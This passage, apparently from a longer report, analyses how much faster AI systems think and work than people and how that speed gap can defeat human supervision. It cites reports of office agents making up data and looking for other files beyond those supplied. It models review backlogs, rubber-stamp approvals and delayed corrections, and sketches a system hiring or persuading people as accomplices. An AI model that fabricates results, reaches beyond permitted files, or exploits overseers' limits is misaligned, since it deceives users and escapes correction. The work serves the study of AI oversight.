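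Critch's readers raised other objections. One pointed out that it was hard to run even small image-recognition models at 60 frames a second on modern hardware. Another argued that a whole brain running ten million times faster would produce more heat than it could shed. A third expected future AI hardware to become more like the brain and lose much of its advantage in clock speed. Several said that a fast mind would still have to wait for motors, deliveries and people, though this affects how quickly it could get results rather than how quickly it could think.

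A reader also suggested a partial answer to the objection about heat. A system could put its most urgent skills into a small, fast program that calls on a slower one when necessary, so not all of it would have to run at top speed. Flies do something like this when they dodge a human hand. This design would help with reflexes, but probably less with planning a takeover or checking a contract.

A reader who rejected a ratio of ten million still found a ratio of 100 "totally plausible", especially for a system that used 100 times as much energy, and thought the argument mostly held. That seems right. At 100 times human speed, a system would do a century of human work in a year, which is more than enough for Wiener's concern about criticism coming too late to apply.

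### How fast models write

Output speed is the easiest thing to measure. Steinhardt assumes that a token averages three quarters of an English word, so multiplying tokens per second by 45 gives words per minute. He takes the human speeds from published studies: about 160 words a minute for speech, 300 for reading and 380 for silent thought in words.

In standard service, frontier models produce roughly 50 to 70 tokens a second. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives a speed of 68.2 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and about 2.5 times that in a mode that costs extra. According to the newsletter *The Sol Also Rises*, Claude Opus 4.8 reaches about 150 tokens a second in its fast mode.

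Specialised hardware has sharply raised the maximum speed. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras builds each processor from a whole silicon wafer and puts very fast memory directly on it. Writing for Cerebras, Er (2026) claims in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that this is 11 times the output speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no loss of quality. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra has had an Ultrafast mode on Nvidia chips since 1 October. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) puts it at up to eight times the standard speed, which would be roughly 400 to 550 tokens a second if Astra's standard speed is similar to that of the other models.

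The highest figure is for a less capable model. Cerebras (2026) claims more than 4,400 tokens a second per user on its new CS-4 system, running GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to use.

| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading | Multiple of silent thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 370 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
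| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 3,100 | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | about 150 | 6,800 | 42 | 23 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 210 | 110 | 89 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 | over 4,400 | 198,000 | 1,200 | 660 | 520 |

In the 0.45 seconds that Bostrom's teacup takes to fall, Claude Opus 4.6 would write about 23 words in standard mode, and GPT-5.6 Sol would write about 250 in Ultrafast mode. Critch's film, which uses a factor of 26, is a reasonable picture of how a person compares with an ordinary fast mode in 2026.

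The two highest speeds are sellers' claims, and "up to" figures are maximums, so customers may get less. A reader commenting on a forum copy of Steinhardt's forecast, *What will GPT 2030 look like*, noted that one version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after its release but later at only 1,200. Such speeds also usually exclude the wait before the first token, and a half-second wait would be longer than the teacup's fall.

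Human thinking speed is even less certain. People seem to think in flashes of a few words. The figure of 380 words a minute counts only those words, and expanding the flashes into full sentences gives about 4,200 words a minute. Models tend to write out their reasoning at length, so the higher figure may be the fairer one for reasoning. It would put Claude Opus 4.6 in standard mode slightly below human speed and GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode at eight times human speed. But models also write finished code and referenced arguments, which people produce much more slowly than they reason. Nobody has a good way to convert a model's words into an equivalent amount of human thought, so any single speed ratio based on text could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

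### Checking a forecast for 2030

Steinhardt's median forecast in 2023 was that models in 2030 would process words five times as fast as people think, with a middle range from half human speed to 20 times. If people think at 380 words a minute, five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second. By early 2026, models' standard modes ran at six to eight times human speed on his measure. Paid fast modes are close to the top of his range, and GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode is well above it.

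He did allow for something like Ultrafast. By his estimate, an operator can replace 125 parallel copies of a model with one copy that runs 25 times faster, but the same hardware then does only a fifth as much total work. A model that normally ran at five times human speed could then run at 125 times human speed for users willing to pay about five times as much. The August 2026 figure of 89 times human speed is not far below that, although it came from a different kind of chip.

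Steinhardt chose five partly because he expected faster output to bring diminishing practical benefits. That is probably true for a person reading a chatbot's answers, since 3,000 words a minute is already ten times faster than anyone reads. But much of an agent's output goes to software, which can process it at that speed. Harris points out that faster responses matter most when an agent has to respond many times in one job, as it writes code, runs it, checks the result and decides what to do next. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep increasing speed well beyond the rate at which their customers can read.

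Steinhardt's forecast could still look more accurate in 2030 than it does now, because larger models are slower on the same hardware. In his tests of one family of open models, a tenfold increase in size cut speed by a factor of about four. If developers make their models much larger, standard speeds could fall back towards his median forecast.

### Timing whole tasks

Writing quickly is different from finishing a job quickly. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 office tasks, such as checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a logo. Three qualified freelancers and four agent set-ups attempted each task. The agents took between 88.3% and 96.6% less time than an average worker, which made them about 9 to 29 times as fast.

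The agents' work was worse, however. Some made up data to produce a plausible result, or looked for other files when they could not read the ones the user had supplied. A speed ratio is supposed to compare the same mental work, and inventing attendance records is not the same work as checking them. These were also models from 2025, and their successors are faster and more capable. The result is best taken as a rough indication that agents could already deliver work, though of lower quality, about ten times as fast as a professional.

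Retries and checking reduce the advantage further. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and an agent seven minutes, a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt, and half the attempts fail. On average the job takes two attempts and 34 minutes, which makes the speedup less than twofold instead of almost ninefold. Even if the agent worked instantly, the job would still take 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect among the freelancers, who were free to use AI tools themselves. Those who used AI to help with steps of their usual method worked 24.3% faster, while those who handed whole stretches of the work to it were 17.7% slower, mainly because they had to verify and debug what it produced.

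This loss disappears if nobody checks. An organisation that accepts the agent's first attempt gets the full ninefold speed, together with the errors.

Agents also spend time waiting for tools, for example while a test runs or a web page loads. If generating text takes up a fraction *f* of a job's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times faster. For an agent that spends 60% of its time generating text, a 14-fold increase in output speed makes the job only 2.3 times faster. At 90%, the job becomes about six times faster. OpenAI's expectations are consistent with this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that the company suggests research teams that used to run experiments overnight and read the results in the morning could instead complete several rounds in a working day, which is a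 substantial gain but less than 14-fold.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons", which measure how long a task a model can complete rather than how fast it works. A time horizon of eight hours means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people eight hours. The model might finish in ten minutes or in two days, and its time horizon would be the same. A doubling of time horizons therefore means that models can do longer tasks, whether or not they have become faster. In practice, time horizons still limit what a model can do with its speed, because a fast model that breaks down after five minutes' worth of human work cannot get far ahead of its supervisors.

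### Many copies at once

A developer can also run many copies of the same model. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. If each worked without a break at nine times human speed, together they would do 45,000 hours of human work during a ten-minute review, or more than 20 years of full-time employment. This estimate ignores the quality of the work and delays from tools, so the real figure is certainly lower, but even a tenth of it would be two years of work.

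Steinhardt explains that a company can run so many copies of a model because training it takes far more computing power than running it, and the company still has the hardware when training is over. The computation used to train GPT-3 would have been enough to run it for about 3,400 years at human thinking speed. For a model of 2030, he estimated 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. The company could complete that work in 2.4 months if each copy ran at five times human speed.

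He adds that copies can learn from one another in a way people cannot. Because they have the same parameters, a developer can average what each has learned and apply the result to them all. A million copies learning at human speed for one day would gain the equivalent of more than 2,500 years of experience.

Like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, many copies help most with work that can be divided. Thirty thousand agents cannot finish a proof of 50 successive steps much sooner than one agent can. Supervisors of a single agent running at 90 times human speed have one long record that is hard to read in time, while supervisors of 30,000 slower agents have to find the important record among 30,000.

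## How much can a fast, moderately smarter system achieve in a slow world?

A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person may not achieve a hundred times as much. The work may be beyond its ability however long it thinks, or the system may spend most of its time waiting for experiments, deliveries and people.

### Speed without ability

Vinge's dog, which thinks at high speed for a thousand years without reaching any human insight, is the usual illustration of the limits of speed. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh turns it into a general objection, arguing that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes Steven Pinker's remark that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems", and adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a faster clock may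 not replace.

In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the AI researcher Yorick Wilks writes that very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. He also claims that faster processors have not in themselves improved the quality of AI, and he credits the improvement to better theories and algorithms and to larger machines.

Speed alone is not intelligence, but Walsh was arguing against a runaway explosion of intelligence, and in the same article he predicted AI of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. Vinge added in brackets that cleverly rewiring a dog's mind before speeding it up might produce something different. A moderately smarter system is more like the rewired dog than the ordinary one.

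Wilks also gives an example that supports the other side. He attributes the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* largely to its pressing the button before its human opponents, whose nerves took time to carry the signal to their hands. He meant this to belittle Watson, which he thought understood nothing, but it fits Wiener's claim that people could lose to a machine that does not exceed human intelligence.

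### Turning time into better answers

Wilks's claim about processing speed has held up less well than his remark about calculators. Developers can now let a model reason for longer before it answers, which often improves the answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect in six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let each model use far more tokens per task than the usual limits allow, and averaged the gains across models.

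| Test | Increase in tokens per task | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. One likely reason is that medical questions depend more on what a model already knows. A model that never learned a drug's side effects cannot work them out by thinking for longer. *GIM* (2026), a study of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, similarly found that raising the thinking budget from medium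 to high improved logical reasoning about twice as much as world knowledge.

More time can even make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 competition mathematics problems, and their accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rose with computation up to a point and then flattened. That point came later on harder tests, but extra computation could not help a model solve a problem beyond its reasoning ability. This is the same limit as in the dog argument, except that researchers can measure where a particular model stops improving.

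*More compute, more capability*, a summary of work at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours.

Using the time this way gives up some of the speed advantage. AISI's token budgets include everything the model reads, rereads and writes. If one token in 50 were newly written, 50 million tokens would include a million tokens of writing. At 68 tokens a second, a typical standard speed, writing them would take about four hours, so the system would be only three or four times faster than a person on a 14-hour task. At 750 tokens a second, it would take 22 minutes. A system that puts more work into each answer therefore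 has a greater need for the high output speeds that developers now sell.

A fast system can also use its extra time to make many attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 95% chance in sixty. If it works sixty times as fast as a person, it can make all sixty attempts while a person makes one, so it could beat an expert who succeeds half the time. More attempts don't help if *q* is zero, as it presumably is for a dog playing chess.

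*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) warns that this simple formula can mislead, because an unfinished attempt may already contain a workable strategy and need only more time. Attempts by the same model are also unlikely to be independent, since they share its blind spots. When McFadyen and colleagues let models keep answering without telling them whether they were right, between 92% and 100% of the runs on three of the tests ended because the model was repeating essentially the same answer, so more time would probably not have produced a different one.

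Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the models' success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the researchers told them whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure uses a lenient measure, which counts a run as successful if any of its answers was right. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then moved on to a worse one. A programmer can run the code and a mathematician can check a formal proof, but extra attempts are worth much less to a diplomat, who may not learn for years whether a concession was wise.

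Finally, a system can divide the work among copies of itself. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that a team of agents without a central coordinator did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating websites, where they could explore different routes. On planning tasks in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, because coordination problems outweighed the remaining room for improvement.

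According to *SquidAgent* (2026), systems that run agents in parallel often miss the expected speedup and can be slower than one agent working alone. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) attributes such losses to communication, synchronisation and duplicated work, all of which can grow with the number of agents, though it finds that structured coordination helps. A hundred thousand copies of a system are therefore unlikely to do the work of a hundred thousand colleagues on one project, though they could come much closer if each worked on an unrelated project.

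### Amdahl's law

Some work is hard to divide, however well the workers coordinate. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives two examples from computing in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). With enough processors, a computer can add a million numbers in about 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. But extra processors help little in calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another, because the computer needs each position before it can work out the next. A job takes at least as long as its longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

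Amdahl's law expresses the consequence. It is the same formula as for agents that wait for their tools, with *p* for the share of a job's time that a system can accelerate and *s* for the acceleration:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *s* = 100, a job goes about nine times faster if 90% of it can be accelerated, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. If only half can be accelerated, it goes about twice as fast.

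| Share that can be accelerated (*p*) | Speedup at *s* = 10 | At *s* = 100 | At *s* = 10,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The dispute over whether machines think a hundred times or ten million times faster than people therefore matters little for most jobs. When *p* is 90%, going from a hundred times to any higher speed makes the job less than a tenth faster. Whether the remaining 10% has to stay slow matters much more. If an engineer can replace most of it with software, so that *p* rises to 99%, the speedup at *s* = 100 goes from 9 to 50.

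The law measures how much sooner a job ends, which can understate the value of speed when there is a deadline. Sandberg describes a Japanese warning system that detects earthquakes and stops trains before the shaking reaches them. A system that took twice as long to respond might be useless, so the last second saved can matter more than all the others. He also notes that in finance the fastest trader may take the whole profit. In such competition, being 10% faster than rivals could be enough.

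### "Thoughts but not results"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly has made the best-known case that the slow share is large. In his Technium essay *Thinkism*, he describes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. Kelly thinks "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

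Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that an intelligence must also engage with the world to get results. No amount of reading will reveal how cells age if nobody has done the necessary experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Faster simulations do not remove the problem, because scientists still have to test them against real cells, which grow at their usual rate.

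Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), although he expects AI to speed up science dramatically. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even such a system would come up against five kinds of limit:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
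- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system much further ahead by being cleverer.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical-trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits all take time to overcome.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

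These limits should apply at least as strongly to a moderately smarter system. But Amodei expects many of them to weaken as AI finds ways round them, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. He also gives a good counterexample to Kelly in CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, so the delay came from the lack of an idea. Protein folding, Kelly's own example, supports both men. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made enormous progress on it, but learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

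An argument about control needs to treat the human constraints separately. Amodei writes that an AI that shared human values would not want to break laws or harm people, but that if an AI did not share them, "we're back to talking about risks". A system that ignored the rules on clinical trials, either because it was misaligned or because it was obeying its owner, would work faster than Amodei's limits suggest.

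Kelly's conclusion that his readers can relax may be sound for people who hope a machine will make them immortal by 2045, but it is much weaker for loss of control. Payments, share trading, correspondence and the scheduling of factories and deliveries already run on software, and a system can change them without waiting for slow physical processes such as cell division. When it needs physical work done, it can hire people or persuade them to help. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes ordering materials, running laboratory equipment and telling people which experiments to carry out, as a senior scientist does with graduate students.

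Human help is slow, but a system could hire many people at once and keep thinking while it waited. If a cell culture takes two weeks to grow, a system that works at 100 times human speed has the equivalent of almost four years to plan the next experiment. Judging by the evidence on longer reasoning, most of that time would add little, but the first few months would probably improve the experiment.

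The people an AI system hired would also be a weakness in any plan that depended on secrecy. A contractor may ask what a package is for, turn up late or call the police, and relying on people gives others more chances to notice what is happening.

### From software to factories

Software has the fewest bottlenecks of any kind of work. A system can write a program, test it, correct it and install copies on thousands of machines without leaving the computer. It can also check most of its attempts automatically, so it can use extra time to write better programs as well as more of them. Long test runs are still slow, and so are the people who have to decide what the program should do. Finding out whether customers will still like an app in six months also takes six months.

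Wilks, who doubted that speed had much to do with intelligence, agreed that very fast trading programs had made fortunes. But a trader cannot learn a company's profits for next quarter by thinking faster, because the company has not yet earned them. Sandberg adds that very fast decisions may rest on too little data. A light sensor that takes readings a thousand times as often receives a thousandth of the light for each one, so random noise can swamp the signal. A program that reacts to every tiny change in a price has much the same problem.

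Speed may help a system more in persuading many people than in persuading one. Once a model writes faster than a person can read, writing faster still doesn't help it persuade that person. Wilks doubted that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be a great success, and he was surely right about a single pupil or negotiation. But GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode could write enough to keep more than a hundred readers busy at once. If only one stranger in a thousand agreed to run an odd errand, a system that wrote to 10,000 could expect ten helpers. This would help a system that needed a few accomplices more than one that needed the consent of a parliament or the trust of a particular official.

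Waiting often takes up most of a laboratory science project. Amodei notes that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years. A system with enough laboratories can run many unrelated experiments at once, but it has to run experiments in sequence when each depends on the last. Amodei thinks many of the most important discoveries in biology are independent of one another, and he estimates that with more talented researchers they could come at least ten times as often. He trained as a biologist, but he calls his essay's predictions guesses.

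Manufacturing is probably the slowest of the five, at least when it means building something new. Concrete has to set, metal has to cool and ships have to cross oceans. Sandberg explains that many physical devices respond more slowly the larger they are, so a system that sends commands in microseconds may still wait seconds or minutes for a crane. The first new factory would take a long time to build, even if a better design needed fewer parts or used existing machines.

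A company may need years to build a power station, but an operator can disconnect it from the grid in seconds, increasingly through software. Physical bottlenecks therefore protect people better against a system that needs to build its own factories than against one that interferes with existing ones.

### What a little more quality adds

Suppose a team needs ten rounds of experiments to find a useful compound, and each round takes 30 days of planning and analysis followed by 30 days in the laboratory. People would finish in 600 days. A system a hundred times faster would do each round's planning and analysis in about seven hours and finish in 303 days. Making it another hundred times faster would save only about three more days. But if it instead chose its experiments slightly better and needed only eight rounds, it would finish in 242 days. Once thinking takes almost no time, a modest improvement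 in judgement saves far more time than any further increase in speed.

In digital work, quality matters mainly because it determines which problems a system can solve at all. An improvement that raises the chance of success per attempt from zero to 5% makes little difference to someone who can try only once, but a system that can try sixty times and check the results would then have a 95% chance of succeeding. Improvements of this kind seem to be common. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models had gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. So a moderately smarter system with a large speed advantage could do much more than either advantage alone would suggest, if it can test its work easily.

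Speed and moderately greater intelligence don't help much when a task requires time in the outside world or information that nobody has. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every day, a forecaster who measured today's weather a thousand times more precisely would gain only about ten more days of useful prediction. A study of a drug's effects over ten years takes ten years, no matter who designs it. Even a very fast system would have to wait for the results, and its supervisors would have the same ten years to decide what to do.

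## How does a difference in speed defeat human supervision?

In software, where there are few physical processes to wait for, a fast system can get ahead of its supervisors. Sandberg distinguishes three ways this can happen. One is direct loss of control, in which supervisors cannot follow what the system is doing, or work out how to respond, quickly enough.

Control can also fail when every part works properly but the system as a whole does not, as with the two bookshops whose pricing rules each set a multiple of the other's price. Fast, dense interaction among the parts may cause the failure, and speed may also let it spread before anyone can react.

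The third kind of failure is asynchrony, in which parts of the system get out of sync. Suppose 50 sales agents share a stock list that updates every ten minutes, and each takes an order every 30 seconds. They will take 1,000 orders between updates, even if the company has only 300 items left. Commands can also get out of sync, as they did between the two agents in Eurasia Review's hypothetical logistics system.

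Sandberg also describes two gaps in speed. A cybernetic gap occurs when a process runs too fast for whatever controls it, so corrections arrive late, as with a thermostat that reacts an hour late. An ethical gap occurs when a process runs too fast for people to decide what it should aim at. Even with good controls, software that has to ration hospital beds in the first days of an epidemic has an ethical gap if doctors and the public take weeks to agree on who should come first.

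Faster machinery can close only the cybernetic gap. An automatic controller may react in microseconds, but someone still has to tell it what counts as a good result, and Sandberg argues that making sense of a new situation and deliberating about it will still happen at human speed. Drone pilots already have this problem. The pilot is the slowest part of the system and lowers its performance, but needs time to make morally responsible decisions, and gets the blame for both poor performance and questionable decisions. Governments may have this problem too. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves time for a telephone call, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

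### Correcting a fault that keeps growing

If errors are separate events, the damage grows in proportion to the response delay. But some faults spread, such as a corrupted file that other programs copy or a mistaken instruction that agents pass to one another. If a fault doubles every *T* hours and the correction takes effect after *D* hours, the fault will have grown by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*). A fault that doubles every two hours will double 12 times in a 24-hour delay, growing by a factor of 4,096.

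| Response delay | Growth if the fault doubles every 2 hours | Growth if it doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 hours | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 hours | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 24 hours | 4,096 times | 16.8 million times |

If a fault doubles every two hours, halving the delay from 24 hours to 12 makes it 64 times smaller. Suppose the 24 hours consist of 12 to notice the fault, eight to understand it, three to decide what to do and one to act. The fault would grow 4,096-fold in that time. An instant off switch would save the last hour and reduce the growth to about 2,900-fold. An alarm that halved the time to notice would reduce it to 512-fold.

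The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that nothing else slows the fault down and that the correction ends it completely. Real faults eventually run out of things to affect, but this limit would do little to protect a company with 3,000 computers, because a fault that began on one of them would reach the last after about 23 hours.

Supervisors cannot always fix a fault in one step. Often they have to make an adjustment, observe the result and adjust again. Sandberg compares this to steering a boat, which sways from side to side if the helmsman reacts too slowly. A fast enough controller can stabilize a process, but one that falls behind can suddenly become worse than no controller at all.

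A simple model shows how fast is fast enough. Let *x* be the size of a disturbance that grows at rate *a* if nobody intervenes. Supervisors push against it in proportion to the last measurement they have, which is *D* hours old:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *D*).

Here *k* is the strength of the correction. If *k* is smaller than *a*, the correction is too weak and the disturbance keeps growing. If *k* is too large, the supervisors go on pushing after the disturbance has gone, drive it the other way and cause swings that get bigger each time. On the borderline between growing and shrinking swings, the disturbance oscillates steadily at some frequency *ω*. Putting a steady oscillation into the equation gives cos(*ωD*) = *a*/*k* and *ω*² = *k*² − *a*², so the swings shrink only if

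*D* < arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²).

The right-hand side approaches its upper limit, 1/*a*, as *k* decreases toward *a*. A disturbance that doubles every *T* hours has *a* = ln 2/*T*, so 1/*a* is about 1.44*T*. If the delay is longer than 1.44 doubling times, no value of *k* will work.

For a disturbance that doubles every two hours, the longest workable delay is about 2 hours and 53 minutes. Shorter delays leave more room for misjudgement. With a delay of half an hour, *k* can range from just above *a* to about eight times *a*. With a delay of two hours, *k* has to be between 1 and 1.7 times *a*, and supervisors could easily miss that range if they did not know how fast the disturbance was growing.

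This model assumes a single quantity, a constant delay, and supervisors who respond only to their latest measurement. Supervisors who could predict the growth and allow for corrections that had not yet taken effect could cope with longer delays. Those who could shut the whole process down would not need to steer it. The limit of 1.44 is therefore not a general law of supervision, but the model does show that trying harder with the same method can be useless or harmful once the delay is too long. If the disturbance grows ten times as fast, supervisors also have to respond ten times as fast.

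### More work than people can review

Even if no fault spreads, AI agents may produce more work than people can check. Suppose 1,000 agents each propose six changes an hour to a company's software, and 20 reviewers, working without breaks, each spend exactly five minutes on every change they check. The agents propose 6,000 changes an hour and the reviewers check 240, or 4%. The company would need 500 reviewers to check them all.

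The company has three options. It can make the changes wait for review, but one eight-hour day then leaves a backlog of about 46,000, which would take all 20 reviewers 24 more working days to clear. It can let 96% of the changes through unread. Or it can have the reviewers look at every change, for 12 seconds each.

If reviewers check a random 4% of changes, one change in a hundred is faulty, and they recognise every fault they see, there is a 91% chance that they will find at least one in the first hour. They would then know that something was wrong, but 57 or 58 of that hour's 60 faulty changes would still get through.

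Reviewers could do better by reviewing only the riskiest changes. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends sorting work this way, with full autonomy for routine tasks, human supervision for moderately risky ones and human decisions for the most dangerous. In the example, this would work if no more than 4% of the changes needed human review and someone could tell in advance which ones. It would work less well if the danger came from a combination of changes that each looked routine.

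*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

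The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, total volume was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many developers reviewing, so the load on each had doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

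The company had taken all three options to some extent. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, many changes went through without human review, and much of the remaining review became less thorough. People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but if 89% is the right starting point for early 2025, the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

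So far there is no sign that this did much harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. This is some evidence that the old reviews had caught little, or that the automated reviewers the company brought in caught enough. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

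Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no detected AI use, so AI authorship does not explain the whole decline, though some of those changes probably involved undetected AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, but fewer than 30% of changes from accounts that submitted hundreds a quarter.

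### Approving without looking

Requiring a person to approve every action may not keep them in control, because they may stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before each command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

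In a more worrying experiment from the same announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

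The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product, an automated check that replaces most permission requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. A simpler explanation is that people who have approved dozens of harmless requests expect the next one to be harmless too.

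Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of these rejections no doubt reflect taste rather than danger. Still, people seem to give more thought to a few large questions than to hundreds of small ones.

Many users eventually stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They were still supervising, but by watching and stepping in rather than by approving actions in advance. This is reasonable for work that can be undone, but not for a command that deletes a database, because the user sees the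 command only after it has run.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. His account relied on six unnamed officers. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists, described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Such a rule does not by itself give analysts the time to follow it.

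Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. Accountability may therefore help, but it doesn't give people five minutes to check when they have only 12 seconds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

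Supervisors may also lose the skills they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because operators who no longer do the work by hand get worse at it. They then have to take over when the machine fails, often when the work is hardest. Bodkin and colleagues cite recent randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

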